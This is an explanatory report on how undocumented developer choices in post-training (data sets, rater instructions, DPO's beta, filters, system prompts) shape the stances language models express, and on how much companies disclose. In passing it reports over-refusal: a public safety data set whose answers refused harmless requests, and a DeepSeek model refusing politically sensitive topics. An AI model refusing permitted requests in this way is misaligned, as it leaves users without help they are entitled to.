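# Undocumented developer choices in post-training and their effect on model values

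## How post-training works and where developers choose

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it is meant to shape how the model behaves. It uses example answers, comparisons between answers, and scores that other models produce. The finished assistant's manner, including what it declines to do and whether it takes sides, depends heavily on this phase.

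Developers seldom set out to give a model a view on a contested issue such as immigration, but they have to pick data sets, hire raters, write instructions and choose settings, and any of these decisions can change how the model answers when a user raises the issue. Companies publish few of these decisions with their reasons, and some are never written down. Anyone keeping or auditing a record of post-training therefore has to identify the decisions and then work out which ones affected the model's answers.

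A model's expressed values are the positions it takes when a question calls for a value judgment. The term refers only to the model's answers, not to any inner beliefs. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked these positions during training and gives two examples to show which questions count. "What is the current immigration rate?" asks for a fact, while "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" asks for a judgment. A value-laden choice is a development choice with at least two reasonable options that lead the model to answer contested questions differently. Because the definition depends on the choice's effect rather than the developer's intent, even a routine numerical setting can qualify, and a page of principles about fairness does not qualify if it changes no answers.

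### From predicted text to an example answer

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, may well not answer the immigration question about closing the gates. It might instead continue with more survey questions, a newspaper column, or an argument in a comment thread. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Bhatia and colleagues had to add "Response:" to get their base models to reply. Even so, a base model already assigns some answers a higher probability than others, and the choice of base model is the first developer choice that could change the final answer.

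Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, by making this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer to it, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to $y$ after $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection, and the logarithm is natural. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 has a loss of 2.53. If training raises the middle probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 1.43.

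This is the same loss as in the first phase of training, as Lambert points out, except that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum and the data are different. The loss measures only how likely the model was to write $y$, not whether $y$ is fair or wise. If the example answers on politics mostly decline to take a side, the model learns to decline too. The data set is therefore the choice to examine at this stage, and Bhatia and colleagues found that it affects the values a model expresses. They trained the same base model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, and on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. WildChat moved the model's answers on immigration towards neutrality, and Alpaca moved them towards support for it. The makers of both data sets wanted to train models to follow instructions, not to shape their views on immigration.

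### One pair of answers

The model can now hold a conversation, and the developer samples two of its answers to the immigration question. Answer A lays out arguments on each side without taking one, while Answer B argues for keeping the borders open. A rater, either a person or another model, picks the better answer.

Whoever writes the question that raters see has to decide what "better" means. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares possible wordings. A rater can be asked which answer best fits company policy, whether most people would find an answer offensive, or whether the system should be able to produce it at all. The rater looks for the developer's view under the first wording and the public's under the second, but can set a rule under the third. These wordings could easily lead raters to choose differently between answers A and B. The instructions will not settle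 every case either, so raters use their own discretion in the rest. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only the better of those on offer, and that both may be wrong.

Many pipelines then train a reward model on these ratings. It gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the usual link between scores and ratings is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

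$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives a 69% probability that the rater prefers A. Training minimises a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing because the formula uses only their difference, so a score has no absolute meaning.

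Developers make an easily overlooked choice when they combine the judgments of raters who disagree. If 100 people judge the pair and 69 prefer A, and the developer keeps all 100 judgments, the loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.8, as in the example. If the developer instead takes a majority vote and keeps one label, the data no longer include the 31 dissenting judgments, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the scores of A and B widens. Coyne would accept the vote where raters merely stand in for the designers, since disagreement is then noise. Where the aim is to estimate what a community thinks, the developer needs to know how the raters split.

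### Preference optimisation and the parameter beta

Preference optimisation trains the model to favour answers of the kind that won. In the form that uses a reward model, the developer looks for the parameters that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the average score of the model's own answers. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the reference. Beta ($\beta$) sets how heavily the objective penalises this movement. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, is used to maximise the objective by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them and slightly adjusting the parameters.

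Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, works straight from the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The winning answer is $y_w$, the losing answer is $y_l$, and the average now runs over the rated pairs. The fraction $\rho(y)$ compares an answer's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference model.

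In a simple example, A and B are the only possible answers, A is the preferred answer, and the reference model gives A 20% and B 80%. At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is 0.693. Some steps later, the model gives A 40% and B 60%. A's fraction is now 2, with logarithm 0.693, and B's is 0.75, with logarithm −0.288. The difference between the logarithms is 0.981. The loss is then 0.645 if beta is 0.1, or 0.478 if beta is 0.5.

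So the same shift in behaviour earns a larger drop in loss when beta is larger, which means the model needs to move less to account for the ratings. To match raters who split 69 to 31, beta times the gap has to reach 0.8. At a beta of 1 a gap of 0.8 will do. At 0.1 the gap must be 8. Carried through to the exact optimum, which Rafailov and colleagues give in closed form, the toy case comes out like this:

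| Beta | Factor by which the odds of A over B grow | Final probability of the neutral answer A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 2,981 | 99.9% |

The raters and the starting model are the same in every row. A larger beta keeps the model near its reference, while a smaller one lets a modest majority among raters become near-certainty in the model. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and this pattern may not hold in practice. Bhatia and colleagues report that smaller values kept the model closer to its reference in DPO, possibly because beta also multiplies the size of each training step, which matters more in a short run. A record that gives beta without the run's length and learning rate may not be enough to determine beta's effect.

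The choice of algorithm can also matter. Bhatia and colleagues applied PPO and DPO to the same preference pairs, built so that the two responses in each pair took different stances on an issue. In their experiments, PPO left the stances learned during SFT almost unchanged, while DPO strengthened the stance the pairs favoured.

Production pipelines are longer than this. According to Lambert, the leading models go through many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, and several developers now train specialist models and distil them into one. Each round has its own data and settings.

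The last place developers make choices is the system prompt, the standing instructions they put before a user's conversation. A sentence telling the model to offer no opinion on political questions could change its response from answer B to answer A without any training. The user may never see that sentence. Lambert describes a hierarchy in which some higher-level instructions stay hidden.

### Four states of a choice

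By this point, people have made at least six decisions about the immigration question, and they could reasonably have made each one differently. What an auditor can learn about a decision depends on what happened to it afterwards.

| State | What exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded | Nothing in writing | A rater settles a conflict between two principles and moves on |
| Recorded without reasons | The option taken, but not why | A settings file that lists beta as 0.1 |
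| Recorded but unpublished | A document, with reasons, inside the company | A memo on how raters should treat political prompts |
| Published | A document, with reasons, that outsiders can read | A released rater guide that explains its rules |

The second state overlaps somewhat with the others, since a company can publish a setting without explaining it or keep the setting private. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only a partial justification, or none, for how raters are used.

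Rater discretion is the clearest source of unrecorded choices. *SEAS researchers expose hidden alignment discretion shaping AI behavior*, a news item from Harvard's engineering school, reports that written principles frequently conflict and that raters often override them. The researchers want developers to document such choices in the data sets. Evidence about unpublished choices is necessarily indirect. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers have disclosed, describes decisions about objectives and data as "shrouded in vagueness and industrial secrecy". Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data together with the methods behind it. Developers have released some individual documents, such as the instructions OpenAI wrote for the raters of InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model.

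Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer left a choice unrecorded or recorded it without publishing it, but the remedies differ. A disclosure rule or a cooperative company can make an unpublished memo public, but no later rule can recover a reason that nobody wrote down. Developers have to record those reasons while they do the work.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists faced a similar problem some years earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible decisions a researcher makes while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop, whom to exclude and what to compare. If the researcher tries several options and reports only the one that worked, the result can mislead even though each decision was defensible. To demonstrate this, they ran a real experiment whose analysis appeared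 to show that listening to a Beatles song made students nearly a year and a half younger.

They also used simulation to measure how much such choices raise the false-positive rate. They drew 15,000 random samples in which no effect existed, so any statistically significant result was a false positive. At the conventional threshold, a single planned test gives a false positive 5% of the time. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. The rate was 7.7% when researchers could add ten more observations per group after a first look, 11.7% when they could decide how to use gender as a control, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three conditions. With all four options available, it was 60.7%.

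Simmons and colleagues were explicit that this requires no malice, only ambiguity about which option is best and a desire for a result. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, went further. They regretted the term "fishing" because it suggests running test after test, so an honest researcher who ran only one will think the criticism doesn't apply. But the choice of that one test may depend on the data. Suppose the hypothesis is that political context affects how Democrats and Republicans do on a maths quiz, and the pattern appears only among men. The researcher has a sensible explanation for that, but would have had another if the pattern had appeared only among women, and would have run a different test.

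The comparison with post-training has become attractive because post-training also involves many reasonable options, results that arrive along the way, and one path reported at the end. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) already applies the idea to behavioural experiments on finished models, where another run costs pennies and abandoned prompts don't appear in the published paper. Training runs cost far more, so an exhaustive search is less likely, but developers still select among runs. Lambert reports that teams often try several learning rates and keep the version that scores best on a held-out evaluation. If that evaluation contains nothing about immigration, the team selects the model's position on immigration without examining it. Ai2 (2026), a research institute that releases its training methods openly, similarly warns that preference training may strengthen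 a behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

The analogy has a limit. Psychologists' choices lead to claims that can be false, but a developer's choices lead to a model, and there is no true stance on immigration against which to count its errors. The 60.7% false-positive rate therefore has no direct counterpart in post-training. It still makes sense to ask how different the model would have been under another reasonable set of choices. Two of the remedies psychologists adopted also carry over: preregistration, which fixes choices in writing before the results are in, and multiverse analysis, which runs many of the alternatives and reports them all.

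## Listing the choices and judging which are value-laden

The easiest way to learn what an inventory of post-training choices should contain is to study pipelines that are almost fully published. An influential early example is Tülu 3, which Ai2 released in 2024 and trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Because its safety data are public, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) could list the 36 topics that the data train the model to refuse. Eleven involve treating the model as a person, and the list also includes "subjective questions". If Tülu 3 declines to say whether immigration should stop, an auditor can start with that list to look for the reason.

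Ai2 used these methods for OLMo 2 and then for the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). Along with *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it released OLMo 2's training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer recipe from a group of Swiss universities, used for two models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team also publishes the charter of principles it trained towards.

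### From the prompts to the system prompt

An inventory can follow the order of the work, starting with where the prompts came from, which ones the team removed, and how many of each kind it kept. For its reasoning model, Ai2 removed SFT examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or a lot of repetition. It also removed examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". *Olmo 3* neither explains nor defines this last filter in its main text. Ai2 probably added it because DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, wrote the answers to the chat and safety prompts. Rager and colleagues found that a related DeepSeek model refuses to discuss topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The record should still state the filter's exact rule, because removing propaganda would leave different data than removing any praise of Chinese policy.

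Ai2 also limited WildChat, a set of real user conversations, to 35% of the prompts in the preference data for its chat model. The only reason Ai2 gives is in a footnote: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too."

The inventory should next cover the example answers, which in these recipes were mostly written by other models. It should name the model that wrote each set and include its prompt. For the Olmo 3 chat model, Ai2 replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. The Apertus team found that the answers in a publicly available safety data set refused harmless requests and sometimes complied with dangerous ones, so it had another model write new answers and a third model check them.

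The balance between safety and helpfulness data needs a separate entry for each training stage because it can differ widely between them. In Apertus, the dedicated safety set makes up about 0.4% of the text examples in SFT, but safety prompts make up nearly 11% of the preference data.

For the larger Apertus model, 24 models answered every prompt, and one of them, Qwen3-235B, scored all the answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team averaged the four scores and paired the best answer with the worst. Xu and colleagues print the grading prompts in full. Under the honesty prompt, a correct and confident answer scores 5 out of 5, and one that declines scores 3. That works for questions of fact, but it's unclear what a "correct" answer to the immigration question would be, and a model that declines to take a side still loses points. Qwen3-235B also supplied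 21.6% of the winning answers, more than any other model, although Qwen3.5-397B had a slightly higher average score. Qwen3-235B may be scoring its own style too generously, or there may be a harmless explanation.

The list also includes loss functions and their settings, where even a fully published number can mislead. In DPO, beta controls how tightly the model is held to its reference. The Apertus team set it to 25 in one run and 0.1 in another, but the loss in the first run divides beta by the length of the answer, so for a 250-token answer the 25 becomes 0.1.

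Teams then choose among the checkpoints, the saved versions of the model. Ai2 ranked candidates by benchmark scores and then asked them "vibe test" questions from an internal benchmark it had written by hand. These questions helped determine which model Ai2 released, so they belong in the inventory, along with the name of whoever judged the replies.

The last entry is the system prompt. Apertus has a short default prompt that names the model and lists the kinds of input it understands. When a conversation has no system message, the training format inserts an empty one. The team states that it does this to keep a user's text from taking the system message's place.

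### What raters are there to do

Several of these entries depend on what raters are supposed to contribute. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) separates two decisions that come before any rating: which qualities raters will judge, and who defines them. A developer can ask which answer is better or name a quality such as harmlessness, and in either case can supply a detailed definition or leave the meaning to the raters. Kirk and colleagues point out that disagreement among raters is an error when the developer supplies the definition, but may be what the developer wants to learn about when raters interpret the term themselves.

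Coyne goes a step further and asks why a developer should defer to raters at all. He finds three possible answers. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, which means that their decision counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct. The answer affects most of the rating process:

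| Role of the raters | Whom to select | How to check their ratings | What to do when they split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own labels, or with other raters | One majority label is usually enough |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Compare with other raters | One majority label is usually enough |
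| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement with designers or other raters | Keep the percentages |
| Hold authority | A random, representative sample | Don't expect agreement with designers or other raters | Use a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

Of the 100 raters, 69 preferred the neutral answer on immigration and 31 preferred the other. If the designers agreed with the 31, whether they could change the label would depend on the raters' role. If the raters were there to apply the designers' judgment on their behalf, 69 of them guessed wrong and the designers can change the label. If they were there as evidence of public opinion, changing the label would falsify the data. If they had the authority to decide, the designers have to accept the result.

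Projects have differed on this. The InstructGPT paper says that the model was being aligned to the researchers' own preferences. The researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant mostly let raters decide what those words meant and did not select them for agreement, which Coyne reads as treating them as sources of evidence. His example of authority is "jury learning", in which a developer decides which groups' judgments count and in what proportion.

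Problems arise when a pipeline mixes these roles. If a company drops raters for disagreeing with its staff, then presents the remaining ratings as the public's view, it appears to have handed over responsibility that it actually kept. Coyne thinks authority is the right role for raters on politically controversial questions, because reasonable people disagree about them and no independent standard settles them. That seems right to me in principle, but the open recipes above are far from this, since their raters are mostly language models, such as Qwen3-235B, which don't represent anyone. For model raters, the inventory should at least record whose judgment the grading prompt is meant to stand in for.

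### Counting the decisions in one short stage

The last stage of training for the smaller Apertus model is short enough that every choice in it can be counted. The model answers a prompt, and a judge model reads the answer alongside the charter and writes a sentence or two of advice. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, is then given the prompt with the advice added and computes the probability of each token in the original answer. Training moves the model towards the teacher's probabilities without giving it the advice.

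The number of decisions depends on how finely they are divided, so counting them requires a rule. Here, a decision is any choice the team could have changed without changing the others, excluding choices of hardware and software. A decision counts as having a reason if the team gave one, even in half a sentence, when describing the stage or its settings.

| Part of the stage | Specific reason | One general remark | No reason |
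|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Kind of prompt; source; number | | Removing overlap with benchmarks; discarding the supplied answers |
| Judge and templates | Judge model; warning against needless refusals; ban on mentioning the advice | | Using the whole charter; short advice without a score; tuning the templates by hand |
| Training | Number of steps; learning rate | Batch size; answers per prompt; warm-up; maximum length; number of tokens compared; clipping limit | Training method; starting checkpoint; reasoning mode off; form of the loss; frozen teacher |
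| Release | Leaving the stage out of the 70-billion-parameter model | | |

That makes 25 decisions. Nine have a specific reason and ten have none, though some of the ten, such as removing overlap with benchmarks, hardly need one. The other six share a single remark that they matter little because the learning rate is small and the run is short. Counting each of the charter's 11 sections as a decision would raise the total to 35, and counting the six routine settings as one would lower it to 20. Comparing totals for two developers therefore requires using the same counting rule for both.

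The reasons for the choices are more informative than the total number. Xu and colleagues report that the model followed the charter better when it criticised its own answers than when an outside judge did, with win rates of 73.2% and 67.4%. But self-criticism lowered maths performance by about 3%, so the team used the outside judge. Because the team gave its reason, readers can see that it accepted weaker adherence to its own principles for better maths, and they can decide whether they agree.

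A recorded reason can also be wrong. The team left this stage out of the larger model because maths scores fell in trials. After the release, it traced the fall to a mismatch in how two training runs split text into tokens. With that fixed, the stage raised the larger model's charter alignment by 2.4% and left most other abilities unchanged. Developers should therefore date each recorded reason and keep the old ones when new evidence comes in.

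A complete record of all five stages would probably list well over a hundred decisions. The SFT text mixture draws on 32 sources and the reinforcement learning mixture on 13, and including each source was a decision. Together with the 25 decisions above, that makes 70, before counting any image or speech data or the filters, graders and settings of the other four stages.

The number of possible pipelines grows far faster than the list. Ten choices with three options each give

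$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

pipeline versions. The charter stage takes two hours on 32 computing nodes, so running that many versions of it one after another would take more than 13 years. Changing one choice at a time needs only 21 runs, but it can miss choices that matter only in combination. Nobody can test everything, so an auditor needs some way to decide which entries deserve attention.

### Three tests and three hard cases

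Three tests can help, and they differ mainly in how much effort they take. The easiest is to check whether the developer described the choice as a matter of values. A charter easily passes this test. But stated intent is a poor guide on its own, because value-laden choices are defined by their effect.

Under the test of foreseeable effect, a choice is value-laden if someone could have named, before training, a contested question on which it would probably change the model's answers, and explained how. Applying the test takes some thought but no computing.

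Measuring a choice's effect is the test that matches the definition of a value-laden choice. The developer trains one version of the model with each option, asks both versions the same contested questions, and checks whether their answers differ by more than seed noise, the difference between runs that are identical except for their random seed. Because this is expensive, it makes sense to use the first two tests to decide which choices to measure, and to call a choice "presumed value-laden" until someone has measured it.

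Suppose a developer removes overly apologetic answers from its SFT data to improve the style. Refusals often contain apologies, and a typical one that Rager and colleagues quote from a DeepSeek model begins "I am sorry". Suppose 100 of 1,000 example answers are refusals. If 80 of the refusals and 20 of the other answers contain an apology, the filter leaves 20 refusals among 900 answers. The share of refusals falls from 10% to 2.2%, and the model may become more willing to give opinions on immigration. The developer could instead have deleted the apologies and kept the answers. Both options are reasonable and their effects foreseeably differ, so this choice belongs on the list even though nobody was thinking about politics.

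It is harder to judge whether a length penalty is value-laden. Ai2 noticed that model graders rate longer answers higher, so for chat data it kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. It accepted lower maths scores at that stage in return for a more concise model. The Apertus team used no length penalty in reinforcement learning because a penalty can turn a good answer's training signal from positive to negative. Neither reason has anything to do with contested questions. Still, setting out both sides of the immigration debate takes more words than arguing for one, so pressure to be brief could make answers more one-sided. It could also make the model decline in a single sentence. Developers can foresee an effect but not its direction, which is a good reason to measure it.

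The learning rate probably isn't value-laden in a run that trains only on maths problems, but in the charter stage it helps determine how far the model moves towards the charter. The Apertus team set it to one fiftieth of the rate it had used in DPO to limit how much the model would change. The learning rate can amplify whatever direction the data push the model in, so the inventory should judge it separately for each stage, alongside the data it acts on.

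### If every choice is value-laden

One objection is that if even a learning rate can count as value-laden, perhaps every choice does, and the label would not help an auditor distinguish between them. Coyne comes close to treating every choice as value-laden when he concludes that pipeline design decisions are moral and political as well as technical.

The definition excludes any choice that changes no answers to contested questions, but the objection still has some force. With enough questions and training runs, almost any change to a pipeline will produce a detectable difference. Testing many choices also produces false positives. If none of the 25 decisions in the charter stage had any effect, and a developer tested each independently at the conventional 5% threshold, there would still be a 72% chance of flagging at least one.

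A choice labeled "value-laden" should come with a statement of what it affects and by how much, such as "moves support for open borders by eight percentage points, with seed noise of two." Auditors need this to judge how much the choice matters. A developer can then set a minimum effect, say five points, below which a choice needs only a line in the log. Above it, the log should also give the alternatives, the reason and the person who decided. The developer should preregister this threshold because it is itself a judgment call.

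## Checking what developers have put on record

Few developers publish a log of their post-training decisions, so an auditor usually has to fill in the inventory from what a company has released. For most commercial models, that means technical reports, which describe how the developer built and tested a model, and system cards, which focus on safety tests and known limits. Two surveys give a good idea of how much these documents disclose. One examines post-training in six model families, and the other scores 13 companies on topics ranging from training data to whistleblower policy.

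### Ten questions about six model families

Ilias Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, wrote the first of these, *Decoding Alignment*. He read the documents for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and asked the same ten questions about each family. Three are about the training objectives: what they were, who chose them, and which takes priority when two conflict. Five are about the ratings: what the raters had to do, how the developer hired and trained them, where the prompts came from, whether anyone filtered the results, and how many ratings there were. The last two are how the developer used the ratings in training and whether it published them.

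The table below summarizes his written findings with three marks. "Answered" means at least one document in the family gives specifics, "partly" means the answer is vague or covers only some of the data, and "absent" means he found nothing.

| Question | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
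| Who chose them | Answered | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Ranking in conflicts | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Raters' task | Answered | Answered | Partly | Answered | Partly | Partly |
| Hiring and training of raters | Answered | Answered | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Choice of prompts | Answered | Answered | Partly | Answered | Absent | Partly |
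| Filtering of ratings | Partly | Answered | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent |
| Number of ratings | Answered | Answered | Absent | Answered | Absent | Absent |
| Use in training | Answered | Answered | Partly | Answered | Partly | Answered |
| Ratings published | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Gemma's documents leave six of the ten questions unanswered, and Qwen's leave five. Gemma may be better documented than this count suggests, since Google built it on methods it had already described for Gemini and may have seen no need to repeat them.

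The first row is full, but an auditor can learn little from it. The goal for all six families is some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, a framework that researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021 because it was "simple and memorable". The neutral answer to the immigration question and the one for open borders could both pass as helpful, harmless and truthful.

Who chose the objectives is one of the least documented items. InstructGPT's developers openly said they used their own preferences, and Anthropic argued in its 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant that researchers shouldn't settle such questions alone. Chalkidis found that later documents dropped these remarks. Google's Gemini 1.5 report names an internal safety council, but describes it as reviewing models, with no clear part in choosing their objectives. Chalkidis concludes that the development team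 probably chose the objectives in every case, on behalf of the company.

No model family's documentation fully answers the question about conflicts, and the partial answers differ. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Meta told the people writing example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. If a user asked for a leaflet demanding that the country expel its immigrants, OpenAI's training rule would favour writing it, while Meta's would favour refusing. For Llama 3, Meta reported experiments on the ratio of adversarial, borderline and ordinary examples, which settle the same conflict through the data mixture instead of a written rule.

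Disclosure has also declined over time, which the table doesn't show because one good early document is enough to earn a model family its mark. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT had about 40 raters, that 53% of them lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, and that three quarters were under 35. It has released nothing comparable since. Anthropic described the raters for its 2022 assistant in similar detail, but for Claude 4 it mainly explained that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers. Chalkidis couldn't find whether or how the developers used human ratings in the newest documents he read, which were for GPT-5 and Claude 4. "Answered" in the GPT column therefore mostly describes a model from 2022, and an auditor should not assume it applies to a current one.

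Secrecy may be only part of the explanation. Chalkidis suggests that developers now prefer to write about reasoning, images and tools, that they may have had nothing new to report about human ratings, and that ratings from models have replaced many of those from people. If he is right about model ratings, his questionnaire also needs an update, because it covers the people who rate answers but not which model did the grading or what its instructions were. A developer could answer all ten questions and still leave out the grading prompt, which was one of the more value-laden entries in Apertus, an open recipe.

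His survey stops at August 2025 and covers only companies, so it leaves out newer commercial models and the open projects, whose developers could fill in nearly every row.

### Thirteen companies and 100 indicators

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers more companies in less depth. It scores each company's flagship model as of May 2025 on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses enough and nothing if it doesn't. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and the image-model company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

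Only a few of the indicators bear directly on value-laden choices. One covers the instructions a company gave to the people who produced its data. Three cover how the company processed the data, why it did so, and the exact technique it used. Another four cover its policy on model behaviour: which behaviours it allows or forbids, what style of response it wants, the default system prompt, and whether users can see the model's intermediate reasoning. The indicator on instructions is one of 12 on data acquisition. The table gives the points for that group and for behaviour policy.

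| Company | Total (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Behaviour policy (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 11 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 4 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 3 |

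On average, companies earned 67% of the points for behaviour policy but only 31% for data acquisition. They are much more willing to publish how a model should behave than what they trained it on. xAI is the extreme case, with three of the four points for policy and none for data. An auditor could compare its model's answers with the stated policy, but would have little information for tracing an unexpected answer back to the training data.

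IBM earned all four points, one for instructions to data workers and three for data processing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned none, and xAI and Meta did not earn the point for instructions. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), acknowledges that Anthropic published rater instructions in earlier research but gives no point for them because it is unclear whether the company still uses them. On processing, Anthropic mentions deduplication and classification among other methods. OpenAI's processing entry in CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* consists of "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks" and a few words on removing personal information and harmful content. An auditor can tell from either description that filters exist, but not whether one of them removed apologetic answers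 and, with them, many refusals.

Even a high score, such as IBM's 95, doesn't mean that a company has explained its choices. The indicator on instructions covers only the five largest sources of human-made data by volume, so a small set of ratings on political prompts might be left out and still determine how the model handles immigration. None of the 100 indicators covers which alternatives a company rejected or how it ranks its objectives when they conflict.

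### Whether disclosure is getting worse

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The last two figures are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the test for 2025, with 55 new indicators, 36 adapted from old ones and nine unchanged. They also made several indicators stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for.

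The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the Index, and all four scored below the 2025 average, which would have been 49 without them. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the Index team wrote their 2025 reports from public information. The team's reports scored about half as high as reports that companies wrote themselves, partly because companies can disclose new information.

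Some of the decline is real. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, and the team found cases where a company had stopped disclosing something. Meta no longer explains its instructions for creating data, its training stages or their objectives. It also published no technical report for Llama 4. Google released a model card and report for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers asked about its public commitments, according to *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

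There is no later score to show whether this has continued. In late July 2026, the project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed the December 2025 edition as the newest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports the fall in transparency, but only for the same year.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further than either survey in one respect, because it requires companies to give reasons for their design choices. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep up-to-date technical documentation. The documentation must cover the training methods, the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and what the model is designed to optimise for. It must also explain where the data came from and how the company cleaned and filtered it. For the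 most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, the company must also describe how it adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable.

On paper, this is close to a decision log, but the Act lets the company judge which design choices are "key". A company would probably include its choice of preference optimisation, but not a rule for ties between raters or a filter for apologies. The Act also doesn't require the company to record its reasons when it makes a choice, so an engineer could write the rationale months later and readers would be unable to tell.

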